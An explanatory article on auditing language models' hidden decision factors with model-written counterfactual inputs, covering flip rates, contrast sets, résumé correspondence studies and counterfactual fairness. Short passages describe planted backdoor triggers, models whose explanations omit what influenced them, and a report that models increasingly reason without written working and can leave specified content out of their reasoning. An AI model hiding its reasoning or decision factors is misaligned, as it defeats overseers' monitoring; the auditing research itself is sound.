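# Using model-written counterfactual inputs to audit hidden decision factors

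## How rewriting an input tests what a model relies on

Counterfactual input testing is a way to find which features of an input change a language model's decisions. An auditor takes an input, such as a loan application, changes only one feature, and compares the model's decisions on the two versions. A second language model can write the changed versions, which makes it practical to test many features over thousands of inputs.

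Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, print one such pair. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 two versions of a loan application with the same financial details, differing only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. The model rejected one version and approved the other, and neither explanation mentioned religion. Its stated reason for the rejection was that the applicant's debts were an insurmountable concern relative to income, but for the approval it wrote that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt-to-income ratio.

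An auditor can infer little from this pair alone, because language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same application submitted twice can get two answers. The evidence is stronger if the difference keeps favoring the same group over many applications, as it did here, where approval was 3.7 percentage points more frequent for minority religions over 2,500 applications. The sentence is then a decision factor, meaning a feature that changes the model's decisions when it changes. It is also an unmentioned factor, because the model does not cite it as a reason (Arcuschin and colleagues use the term "unverbalized bias"). Both labels describe only the model's inputs and outputs, not how it processes the sentence or whether the sentence's influence is unfair. Arcuschin and colleagues treat a detected factor as a candidate for further audit and not as "a finding of discrimination".

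In such a test, the audited model makes the decisions, and a second model, the rewriter, produces changed versions of its inputs, called counterfactual inputs. The target attribute is the feature the rewriter is told to change. Anything else it alters is an off-target change. For example, a rewriter told to add a sentence about religion may also correct the applicant's spelling.

Auditors may look for protected attributes, spurious cues or backdoor triggers. Protected attributes are traits, such as race, sex or religion, whose use in decisions is restricted by law. For American lenders, the restriction comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) ties the lending part of a fairness benchmark to these rules. A spurious cue is a feature that went with the right answer in training but does not make the answer right.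 If most of the good applications in a training set happened to use one branch's form, the form could become such a cue. Something similar can happen within a single prompt. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an early experiment in which the position of the answer followed a pattern across a prompt's worked examples. The pattern influenced the models' answers, but their explanations never mentioned it. A backdoor trigger is a phrase or pattern that someone planted in training to switch on a behaviour the model does not otherwise show, such as approving any application that contains a certain odd string of words.

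### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

Researchers use the word "counterfactual" for two kinds of investigation. In the first, the auditor picks a feature in advance and measures its average effect over many inputs, as in the religion test. In the second, the auditor starts from one decision and searches for the smallest edit that would change it. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) use the word in this second sense in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*. Their example is a rejected borrower who would have received the loan had the amount been $16,000 lower. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) draw the distinction explicitly in *RATE*. They want to measure the average effect of an attribute on the scores that reward models give to responses, which developers use to train other models.

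The two investigations can give different results for the same model. Suppose a sentence about religion slightly raises every applicant's chance of approval. It will change the decision only for applications near the borderline. For someone who asked for far too much money, the smallest edit that reverses the rejection changes the amount, and a search may never turn up religion. A search may also find that a different job title would have reversed one rejection, even though job titles make almost no difference on average. A rejected applicant probably wants the search, but a regulator who suspects that the model weighs religion needs to know the average effect of mentioning it.

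Randomness also complicates the search. As Goethals and colleagues point out, running the same prompt again may produce the change the auditor was looking for, so the auditor has to ask which edit makes a different outcome likely.

### The average treatment effect

Statisticians call the average in question the average treatment effect. Write M(x) for the audited model's decision on input x, with 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. The effect of a feature is then

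E[M(x with feature) − M(x without feature)],

where E stands for the average over inputs and, if the model is random, over runs. Each pair contributes 1, 0 or −1. For yes-or-no decisions the result is the difference between the two acceptance rates, here called the net effect. M can also be a score. Morla and colleagues ask for an interest-rate tier from 1 to 5 alongside each approval, because a qualified borrower steered into a dearer tier loses money even with the loan granted.

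Comparing approval rates between existing applications that mention religion and those that don't can mislead, because applications that differ in one respect usually differ in others. Reber and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which the negative texts also have more typos and sloppier formatting. The difference in average score between negative and positive texts then reflects typos and formatting as well as sentiment, so it can show a large "effect" of sentiment on a reward model that is completely insensitive to it. More data of the same kind does not help, because the new negative texts will also have more typos. The rewriter's job is to supply what the dataset lacks, a second version of each text with only the sentiment changed.

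### Flip rate and net effect

In a hypothetical audit, a rewriter produces 1,000 pairs of loan applications, each with one version that includes a certain sentence and one that doesn't. The audited model decides each version once, and the auditor can then count the decisions.

| | Approved without the sentence | Rejected without the sentence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Approved with the sentence | 500 | 60 |
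| Rejected with the sentence | 40 | 400 |

The two decisions differ in 100 of the 1,000 pairs. These are the discordant pairs, and their share of the total, 10%, is the flip rate. The model approves 560 applications with the sentence and 540 without it, so the sentence's net effect is to raise the approval rate by 2 percentage points. The 900 pairs with matching decisions affect both figures only by counting towards the total.

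The flip rate measures how often the two versions got different decisions, in either direction. The net effect measures whether the sentence helps or hurts on balance, and by how much. Neither measure determines the other. If the discordant pairs had split 50 to 50, the flip rate would still be 10% and the net effect would be zero, even if the sentence reliably helped one group of applicants and harmed another. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) computes flip rates sample by sample because opposite reactions might cancel out in the aggregate.

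The flip rate also counts noise. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a clinical agent ten times on each of sixteen invented patient cases without changing anything, and compared the runs in pairs on six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient. The decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. If loan decisions were as unstable, a 10% flip rate might be mostly noise for one model and well below the noise level for another.

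The algebra is short. Let p₀ be the probability that the model approves a given application without the sentence, and p₁ the probability with it. Two runs of the version without the sentence disagree with probability 2p₀(1 − p₀), and two runs of the other version with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁). One run of each version gives a flip with probability p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀). Multiplying out, Bellibatlu and colleagues obtain

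expected flip rate = average self-disagreement of the two versions + (p₁ − p₀)².

The expected flip rate rises only by the square of the effect. If the sentence raises an applicant's chance of approval by 2 percentage points, it adds 0.0004, or 0.04 of a percentage point, to the expected flip rate, which is too little to detect against the noise in any realistic audit. If the same shift applies to all applicants, the net effect is the full 2 points. So a flip rate no higher than the model's self-disagreement is poor evidence that the model ignores a feature. Self-disagreement is greatest where p is near one half. In the clinical study, 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision came out the same in all ten runs, so all the noise came from the other 21.

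An auditor can test for a direction with McNemar's test, which excludes the pairs that agree and measures how unevenly the discordant ones split. If the sentence has no effect, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin toss. A hundred tosses split at least as unevenly as 60 to 40 about 5.7% of the time, so the invented audit falls just short of the conventional 5% threshold. Ten times as many pairs with the same percentages would split 600 to 400, which would almost never happen by chance.

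Auditors can also reduce the noise. Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always takes the most likely next word, removed all self-disagreement from three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own hardware. A model reached through a company's servers still disagreed with itself in 22 of 960 comparisons. Taking the majority of five runs removed 39% of the noise in their main model, but the audit then tests a system that votes, while the deployed system may well run only once per input.

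Audits that compare more than two versions of an input need extra care with the baseline. Morla and colleagues give each profile six names and measure the gap between the highest and lowest score. Even when the names have no effect, noise makes the gap among six scores larger on average than the gap between two, by a factor of about 2.25 if the noise follows a bell curve. In an earlier draft, they compared the six-name gap with the difference between two runs, found a ratio of about 2.4, and interpreted it as substantial disparity. Rerunning an unchanged input also doesn't capture the model's sensitivity to wording. To measure that, auditors use a paraphrase baseline, which is the change in output when the input is reworded but keeps its meaning.

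### Why auditors do not simply ask the model

Asking a model what influenced its decision is not a dependable way to find out, and neither is reading its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) found that when models used a hint in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won’t Say So* (2026), researchers injected reasoning that changed models' answers, then asked the models for an explanation. For the most extreme hints, the models failed to disclose the influence more than 90% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable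 are weakening. The technical paper behind that report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI anticipated. According to a Chinese news report on AISI's results, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Weighing a sentence in a loan application presumably takes much less reasoning. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words, and AISI has no figures on how often it happens in ordinary use. Comparing a model's decisions on paired inputs avoids these problems because the size of the effect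 does not depend on how the model explains itself.

### What the inference needs

An auditor can infer from paired decisions what a model relies on only if the rewrite changed the feature and nothing else that matters, and if the feature was among those tested.

If a rewrite fails to change the feature it targets, a factor the model relies on will look as if it has no effect. The failure can be subtle because the instruction partly defines the feature. Reber and colleagues note that a rewriter told to make a response "more helpful" may do something different from one told to make it more helpful by adding relevant information. Audits using these two instructions would then measure different attributes but call both "helpfulness". Their remedy is to read a sample of the rewrites, adjust the instruction, and repeat.

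Off-target changes are harder to catch by reading samples, because they can be small and spread over the whole text. When GPT-4o rewrote responses, for example, it nearly always corrected typos, whichever attribute it was told to change. Whether this matters depends on the audited model. In the loan audit by Arcuschin and colleagues, a more formal tone raised approvals by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points in two of Google's Gemma 3 models, effects about as large as that of religion in Claude Sonnet 4. If a rewriter polished an application's prose while adding a sentence about religion, the polish alone could produce a result of that size. An off-target change can also offset a real effect and hide it. Arcuschin and colleagues used another language model to screen the rewrites for off-target changes. This step removed 42% of the candidate features, though they accept that some flawed rewrites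 may still have passed.

The remaining condition is that the auditor tested the feature at all. This matters most when an audit finds nothing, because the model may rely on a feature that was never tested. In the same study, a language model proposed the features to test after reading 30 inputs from each dataset, and the pipeline could detect only what that model proposed. Protected attributes are easy to identify because the law lists them. Spurious cues are harder, since they can be almost anything that happened to accompany the right answers in training. Whoever planted a backdoor trigger may have chosen a phrase that ordinary applications never contain, so an auditor could run thousands of careful rewrites without including it.

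## Human-edited test pairs and the move to model-written ones

Before language models could rewrite text reliably, people edited test examples by hand, mostly to find out whether a text classifier had learned its task or a shortcut. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) describe a shortcut in a popular dataset of sentence pairs, where a classifier has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A classifier they trained on the second sentences alone still labelled 69% of the test pairs correctly, about twice the score from always giving the most common answer. Because it never saw the first sentences, it must have learned the wording habits of the people who wrote the second ones.

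An edit that changes the correct answer but little of the wording can expose such a shortcut, which an ordinary test set misses because its writers have the same habits as the people who wrote the training data.

### Pairs edited by hand

Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers to reverse the verdict of about 2,500 IMDb film reviews. The workers had to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. In one review, a sports film's "worst ever" scene became its "wildest ever", and 3 stars out of 10 became 8. Workers spent about five minutes on each edit and earned 65 cents for it. The whole project, which also covered sentence pairs, cost $10,778.

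A small neural network trained on 1,707 original reviews classified 79.3% of unedited test reviews correctly but only 55.7% of edited ones, where guessing would give 50%. The accuracy of BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of other text, dropped much less, from 87.4% to 82.2%.

The researchers then added the edited reviews to the training set and called the result counterfactually augmented data. The small network now scored 81.5% on original reviews and 92.0% on edited ones. Training on the same number of unedited reviews left it at 59.6% on the edited ones, so extra data alone does not explain the gain. The edits helped by removing misleading cues. In the original reviews, "horror" went with bad verdicts and "romantic" with good ones, and simple classifiers gave both words a lot of weight. Workers reversing a verdict had no reason to change the genre, so in the combined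 set horror films are praised about as often as they are criticized, and "horror" no longer predicts the verdict.

Hand-made pairs also have faults. BERT learned to tell edited reviews from original ones with 77.3% accuracy, so the workers had left recognisable traces. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses another weakness, which arises when workers rely on simple patterns and change only a few of the features that matter, leaving the training pairs incomplete. Researchers have since used models to write some of the edits. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), Howard, Singer and colleagues had a language model make larger, looser edits, which in some settings produced better sentiment classifiers than the human-made pairs did.

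Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) turned hand editing into a general testing method in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. A contrast set is a small group of inputs close to one test example, usually with a different correct answer. Experts, mostly the people who had built the dataset, wrote the edits without looking at any model's output, so that the test would not be tailored to one model's mistakes. In one negative film review, "fails miserably to create any meaningful connection with the audience" became "it creates a deep connection with the audience". Most edits took one to three minutes.

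They did this for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. Scores fell on all ten, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. The last column below gives the share of contrast sets on which the model got every version right, including the original.

| Task | Original test (%) | Contrast set (%) | Every version right (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| For or against a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
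| Yes-or-no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Reading with arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Grammatical attachment | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

On film reviews, researchers who had not written the edits scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions, and the largest human drop on the four datasets they checked was 6.8 points, so the edited examples were not simply harder. Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A low score can show that a model has the task wrong, but a high score can't show that it has the task right, because nobody can write every nearby example.

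Gardner and colleagues advised against automating edits that change the answer, because a program that made them would usually have to be able to do the task already. That was a good reason to use people in 2020, but it no longer applies to texts like film reviews, which language models can now both judge and rewrite.

### When the right answer changes and when it doesn't

A contrast set changes an input so that the correct answer changes, then tests whether the model's answer changes too, whereas the kind of audit described in the previous section changes something that should not matter and tests whether the model's answer stays the same.

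Suppose a classifier treats the word "horror" as a sign of a bad review. To build a contrast set, an editor takes a review that pans a horror film and rewrites the opinion as praise, leaving the genre alone. The right answer is now "positive", but the classifier still answers "negative" because the word "horror" remains. An auditor would instead take a review that praises a horror film and change the film to a romance, leaving the praise alone. The right answer is "positive" both times, but the classifier's answer changes from "negative" to "positive" because the word "horror" is gone.

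A contrast set requires a correct label for each input. Film reviews come with star ratings, but most loan applications have no agreed right answer, so an auditor usually can't say which of two conflicting decisions was the mistake. The audit requires only a judgement that the feature being tested should make no difference. It also identifies the feature that affected the decision, whereas a classifier's failure on a contrast pair could be caused by the genre, an actor's name or anything else the editor left in place.

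An audit can't detect a model that is consistently useless. A lender's model that rejects everyone has a flip rate of zero for every feature, but a contrast set would expose it at once. Contrast sets can miss weak cues, though. If genre changes a classifier's decision only on lukewarm reviews, a set of strongly positive and strongly negative reviews will not reveal the effect.

Gardner and colleagues distinguish contrast sets from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to change the model's decision without changing the right answer. An audit pair also keeps the right answer fixed. But an attacker looks for an alteration that changes the decision, while an auditor chooses the feature first and also counts the pairs on which the decision stays the same.

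### From word lists to instructions

Fairness auditors had cheaper methods than paying editors. They filled templates such as "I am a [adjective] [identity]" with different groups, or deleted or swapped listed words in real texts. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022) describes the drawbacks of these methods. Template sentences don't look much like the text a classifier processes in use, and word swaps can produce nonsense. A word list also covers only the terms its writers thought of. One online comment in the paper's data mentioned "JPFO" (Jews for the Preservation of Firearms Ownership), which a list containing "Jews" and "Jewish" would miss.

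Polyjuice, which Wu and colleagues released in 2021, was an early attempt to automate varied edits with a language model. They trained GPT-2, an early text generator, on existing collections of counterfactual pairs, according to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021). Given a sentence and, optionally, a code for the kind of change, such as negation, the model writes variants. According to *TIGTEC* (2023), this approach does not generalise, since many tasks have no such pairs to train on.

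Fryer and colleagues dropped that training step. They prompted LaMDA, a Google dialogue model with 137 billion parameters, with a few general examples of rewriting, a real comment and a plain instruction such as "make this not about Muslims". They could target a different attribute by changing the instruction. In one case, LaMDA turned a comment about Muslim women and headscarves into one about Jewish men and yarmulkes without changing the argument.

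LaMDA wrote up to 16 versions of each comment. Automatic filters discarded those too far from the original in wording or meaning, along with those that a small classifier thought still mentioned the attribute. Three of the authors then rated the best remaining version, without knowing which method had produced it, on four questions:

- Is it fluent and consistent?
- Does it still refer to the attribute, openly or by implication?
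- Does it deserve the same label, toxic or not toxic, as the original?
- How close is it in meaning, from 0 to 4?

A usable rewrite had to pass the first three questions and score at least 2 on the last, which allowed some changes of topic. The question about the label checked that the right answer had stayed the same. They also started only from comments that almost all earlier raters had found harmless, because removing a slur that makes a comment toxic changes the right answer.

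They compared four methods on 200 comments that mentioned Islam.

| Method | Fluent (%) | Attribute removed (%) | Same label (%) | Usable (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Deleting listed words | 46.6 | 87.6 | 99.5 | 33.0 |
| Swapping listed words | 96.5 | 88.7 | 100.0 | 84.5 |
| Polyjuice | 71.2 | 15.4 | 88.8 | 10.5 |
| LaMDA | 95.7 | 71.1 | 96.3 | 62.3 |

The word list did better here, partly because most vocabulary about Islam has a Christian counterpart. In a smaller comparison on comments about Judaism, sexual orientation and transgender people, the two methods were about equal, with between 35% and 51% of rewrites usable. Replacing "transgender athletes" with "cisgender athletes" leaves the subject in place, because people rarely write "cisgender" unless they are discussing transgender issues. Many of LaMDA's failures came from the filtering. Of 200 top-ranked rewrites that failed,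 105 had a plausible alternative lower in the ranking, and choosing those would have raised the success rate to about 75%.

The choice of method also affected the audit's result. Fryer and colleagues ran the usable pairs through Perspective API, a classifier that estimates how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic. Replacing Islam with Christianity lowered the score by 0.08 on average, while LaMDA's rewrites lowered it by 0.15. The researchers suspect that the classifier treats all mentions of religion as somewhat toxic, in which case a swap between two religions hides most of the effect. The two figures measure different effects because the swap compares Islam with Christianity, while many of LaMDA's rewrites compare it with no religion.

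Later auditors have kept the plain instruction but replaced much of the human rating with screening by another language model, as Arcuschin and colleagues did in their loan audit. This makes large audits affordable, but it is unclear how far to trust a rewrite that no person has checked.

### Comparing model-written edits with human ones

One way to answer is to have people and a model make the same edit, then check whether the audited model reacts the same way to both versions. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) provides the human edits. Crowd workers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing one aspect at a time among food, service, ambiance and noise, which gave 15,089 texts in all. In a simplified example, a worker edits the service in "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" by making the waiter friendly, and leaves the food unchanged. Five other workers checked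 each edit, and 99% of the edits achieved their goal.

Workers also gave each review a star rating, so the dataset can be used to measure how much each aspect affects human readers. Changing a review's description of the food from bad to good raised the rating by 1.84 stars on average, and the same change for service raised it by 0.98. For a BERT classifier trained on unpaired reviews, the increases were 1.90 stars for food and 1.42 for service, so it had learned roughly the right weight for food but gave too much to service.

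Abraham and colleagues used the human edits to score methods that estimate a concept's effect without the edited text, including some that alter a model's internal representations. Most did no better than matching, a simple baseline that finds another real review with the desired combination of aspects and compares the classifier's predictions for the two reviews.

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, then tested rewriters on the same reviews. They prompted the rewriting model to change a named aspect and hold the others fixed. They compared how the audited model's output shifted after a human edit with how it shifted after a model-written one. An error of 0 means the two shifts were identical.

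ChatGPT had an average error of 0.30 with three worked examples in the prompt and 0.32 with none. A much smaller model trained on thousands of human edits did slightly better, at 0.28. So a prompted general-purpose model came close to a specialised one that needed human pairs to learn from. Averaging over ten rewrites of each review lowered ChatGPT's error slightly, to 0.28 with examples and 0.29 without. The best matching method had an error of 0.52, and picking a random review with the right value for the target aspect had an error of 0.66.

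An error of 0.30 is still well above zero, though some of it may come from normal variation between editors. When Kaushik and colleagues gave two workers the same film review to edit, the words the workers changed overlapped by only about a quarter.

A second experiment by Gat and colleagues is less reassuring for auditors. They audited a classifier on which a tweet writer's apparent age, gender or job had only a weak effect. GPT-4 wrote the reference edits that varied these traits, so the comparison involved no human editing. ChatGPT's rewrites again gave a much lower error than random matching for the size of the shift. For its direction, on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated, they scored 0.74, against 0.85 for random matching. This suggests that when an effect is small, as most effects in fairness audits are, a single rewrite is weak evidence about its direction.

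### LIBERTy and the problem of knock-on changes

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, doubt that human edits are the right standard. They think doing well on CEBaB shows that a rewriter edits as people do, which is easy on short restaurant reviews. They built three datasets in which they specified the causes themselves. The datasets contain patients' descriptions of symptoms, job applicants' personal statements, and interviews in which nurses give details such as their age and department. A model predicts from each interview whether the nurse will experience violence at work. Equations with random noise set each person's traits, and GPT-4o turned the traits into a text of about 300 words. To make a counterfactual, they changed one trait, kept the noise the same, recomputed every trait that depends on the changed one, and had GPT-4o write the text again from the same outline.

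One of their pairs starts with a male nurse called James. In the equations, a nurse's department depends on gender and race. For James's race it is

department = 0.5 × gender + 0.4 + noise, rounded to a whole number,

where male is 1, female is 0, psychiatry is department 2 and intensive care is department 1. If the noise is 0.8, a man gets 1.7, which rounds to psychiatry, and a woman gets 1.2, which rounds to intensive care. The counterfactual James is therefore a woman who works in intensive care. A human editor told to change only the gender would have left the nurse in psychiatry.

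The ranking reversed under this standard. Rewrites by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average error of 0.55, compared with 0.34 for the best matching method. Toker and colleagues also checked how often each method correctly judged which of two changes had the larger effect on an output. The rewrites scored 0.49, about chance, and matching scored 0.74.

They attribute this to the rewriter editing according to its own assumptions without having seen the rules behind the data, whereas matching retrieves texts that those rules produced. A test of different prompts on the personal statements supports this explanation. One prompt told Gemini to keep all other traits fixed, and another listed the traits that might change as a consequence and let Gemini decide. Toker and colleagues call the second prompt the best performer and use it in their main comparison, but their figures favour the first, with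 an error of 0.54 against 0.57. Allowing Gemini to make knock-on changes did not help when it had to guess what they were. A more capable rewriter might write better prose but still have no way of knowing the invented equation for departments.

This result is weaker evidence against model-written edits than it first appears. LIBERTy's reference values measure the effect of gender together with everything that follows from it, such as the department, while an auditor who wants to know whether a model reacts to gender itself would keep the department fixed. The reference texts also differ in more than their traits. In the nurse example, GPT-4o rewords the opening exchange and drops James's name, so the "true" effect includes the audited model's reaction to new wording. Matching also had an advantage, because the winning version measured similarity with a DeBERTa model trained to predict the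 same labels as the audited models. It did best by far when the audited model was also a DeBERTa, with an error of 0.16 against 0.50 for the rewrites. When the audited model was GPT-4o, the errors were closer, at 0.48 for matching and 0.58 for the rewrites.

Because the causes are known, Toker and colleagues can also compare a model's reactions with the effects built into the data. They measure a reaction by adding up the absolute changes in the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers. For gender in the nurse interviews, the equations imply a change of 1.27. A small Qwen model trained on the data changed by 1.31, and GPT-4o, which was not trained on it, changed by 0.59. The researchers conclude that models not trained on the data, such as GPT-4o, are less sensitive to demographic traits, probably because their developers trained them to be. For race in the same interviews,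 however, GPT-4o's reaction was 0.72, the largest of the five models and well above the 0.48 that the equations imply.

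## Paired résumés and the problem of changing only race or sex

Economists used matched applications to test human employers long before researchers used them to test language models. In a correspondence study, researchers answer job advertisements with fictitious résumés that are similar in quality but differ in a signal of race, sex or another trait, and count the replies. The best-known example is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published in 2004.

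For "Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?", Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent almost 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, office and customer-service jobs in Boston and Chicago. They answered most advertisements with four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a name common among white Americans, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a name common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names, or about one in 10 and one in 15. Stronger qualifications raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding ones.

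An employer would notice the same résumé arriving under two names, so the résumés in each set of four had to differ, and only the averages are informative. A language model has no memory of the first submission when it receives the second, so an auditor can submit an identical résumé under both names and see which decisions change. Large samples are also inexpensive. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment in which five models scored about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned qualifications and showed patterns of bias that differed markedly from those of human employers.

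### What else a name signals

The usual objection to Bertrand and Mullainathan's result is that names signal class as well as race. An employer may reject an applicant named Lakisha because they guess that she grew up poor.

Bertrand and Mullainathan chose the names from Massachusetts birth records, which also list the mother's education, so they could check whether names associated with less educated mothers got fewer callbacks within each racial group. They found no significant relationship. Aisha had the lowest callback rate of any name, 2.2%, although women named Aisha had better educated mothers than most women with the other Black-sounding names. Women named Latonya had the least educated mothers, and that name had a callback rate of 9.1%.

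This answers only part of the objection. Each name appeared on too few résumés for its callback rate to be precise, so the test could have missed a modest class effect. The test also uses the real background of people with each name, whereas an employer acts on an imagined one. S. Michael Gaddis found in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (2017) that people are less likely to recognise a name as Black if it is more common among the children of highly educated Black mothers. An auditor who picks names that clearly signal race will therefore tend to pick names that also signal class.

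### Changing the person instead of the text

Swapping the name on a résumé leaves the rest of it unchanged. In *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus, Chris Russell and Ricardo Silva proposed a more demanding comparison. They ask what the decision would have been if the same person had belonged to another group and their life had differed accordingly.

The definition requires a causal model, which is a set of equations stating how each trait depends on others and on background factors. Let A be the protected attribute, X the other things known about the person, U the background factors and Ŷ the decision. The decision is counterfactually fair if, for every possible outcome y and every other group a′,

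P(Ŷ with A set to a equals y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ equals y | X = x, A = a).

Both sides condition on the facts about the actual person. To calculate the right-hand side, the auditor infers U from those facts, changes A, recomputes everything that depends on A, and reruns the decision. A decision that uses only traits unaffected by A always satisfies the definition.

Suppose that in some profession women lose two years of experience on average to caring for children, so that

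years of experience = 10 − 2 × female + background factor,

where female is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. A woman with nine years of experience has a background factor of 1. If she had been a man, according to this equation, she would have had eleven years. Now take two invented screening models. The first accepts anyone with at least ten years of experience. The second does the same, but credits women with two extra years.

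| Screening model | Her résumé | Same résumé, man's name | Counterfactual man, 11 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years required | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Two extra years for women | Accept | Reject | Accept |

The first model passes only the name-swap test, and the second passes only the counterfactual fairness test. A regulator who forbids any use of sex in the decision would object to the second model, while one who wants to undo the effect of career breaks would object to the first, so neither test can replace the other.

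The causal test also depends on equations that nobody has for real applicants. LIBERTy, the synthetic dataset in which a nurse's gender influences the department, includes such counterfactuals because its equations were written for the dataset. An auditor who believes that women in the profession lose one year of experience instead of two will get a counterfactual man with ten years of experience.

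### Whether race and sex can be switched at all

In *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue that there is a more basic problem than unknown equations. They question the assumption that sex is a separate attribute that causes a person's other attributes.

A causal model that includes sex as a variable treats the arrows leading out of it as independent parts. A modeller can alter or delete the arrow from sex to career breaks, and the variable is still supposed to represent sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call this assumption modularity. They argue that it fails for social categories because many supposed effects of sex, such as expectations about who looks after children or which occupations suit women, are part of what it means to be a woman in a given society. They call such relations constitutive. Purchasing power is similarly part of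 what makes a banknote money, rather than an effect of the banknote. If nobody would accept the note in payment, it would no longer be money, even if the printing were unchanged.

If this is right, both ways of constructing the counterfactual have a problem. If an auditor removes every social consequence of sex, only a bodily trait remains, and reacting to that trait alone isn't what makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong. Keeping the consequences means deciding which of them belong to sex and which are separate qualifications. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that this decision is partly moral, because it depends on what people think it would be wrong to hold against a woman, and that a causal diagram cannot be used to make it.

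Kohler-Hausmann had made a similar case about race in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, a 2019 law review article. Its title refers to a television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, goes out made up as a white man and discovers that shopkeepers give white people newspapers for free. In the sketch, race can be switched while the person stays the same. Someone preparing paired résumés faces the same problem in practice, because they must decide whether Greg keeps his high school, neighbourhood and sailing club membership when he becomes Jamal. Keeping them all may produce an applicant whom employers find unusual, but changing them makes the two résumés differ in more than one feature.

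Defenders of paired tests reply that the test changes a signal of race, not anyone's race, and measures the response. D. James Greiner and Donald Rubin made the general version of this argument in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* in 2011. Nobody can assign a race to an applicant, but a researcher can change what a decision-maker perceives. The reply suits language models especially well because a model receives only text, and the effect of replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" is as well defined as the effect of replacing any other word.

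The reply keeps the measurement valid but limits what it shows, because the result applies to a particular signal, and another signal of the same trait may produce a different result. For this reason, DiscrimEval, a benchmark of hypothetical decisions, uses both stated demographics and names. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, reports on a November 2026 study of résumé screening in which a first name signalled the applicant's gender. Five of six language models recommended lower pay for women in occupations with a large pay gap, but GPT 5.4 did the opposite.

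The defenders also have to accept that the auditor chooses what to hold fixed. An auditor who changes the name on a résumé but leaves in the career break is treating the break as a legitimate ground for rejection, or at least as a matter for another test. An effect of the string "Jamal" is also evidence about race only because of what the name means to people. The auditor therefore still needs the social knowledge Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say is required, but to interpret the result rather than to obtain it. The defenders' reply seems sufficient to me for the narrow question of whether a model's decisions respond to a racial signal.

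### When a word swap produces a bad test

Even an auditor who claims only to test a signal needs the rest of the text to keep making sense. Automatic word swaps often garble the text, which may itself change the decision. *HInter* (Souani, Soremekun and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that changes two attributes at once, such as race and gender, and checks for this problem. The tool replaces words found in a list, then discards the new text if its parts of speech or the grammatical relations between its words don't match the original closely enough. One swap failed this check because it put "him" where the original had "his".

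The check discarded 97.58% of about 132 million altered texts. Souani and colleagues ran the discarded texts through 16 classifiers trained on legal documents to see what difference the check made. Without it, the tool would have reported 8.4 million changed decisions as bias, 90.71% of them from the discarded texts.

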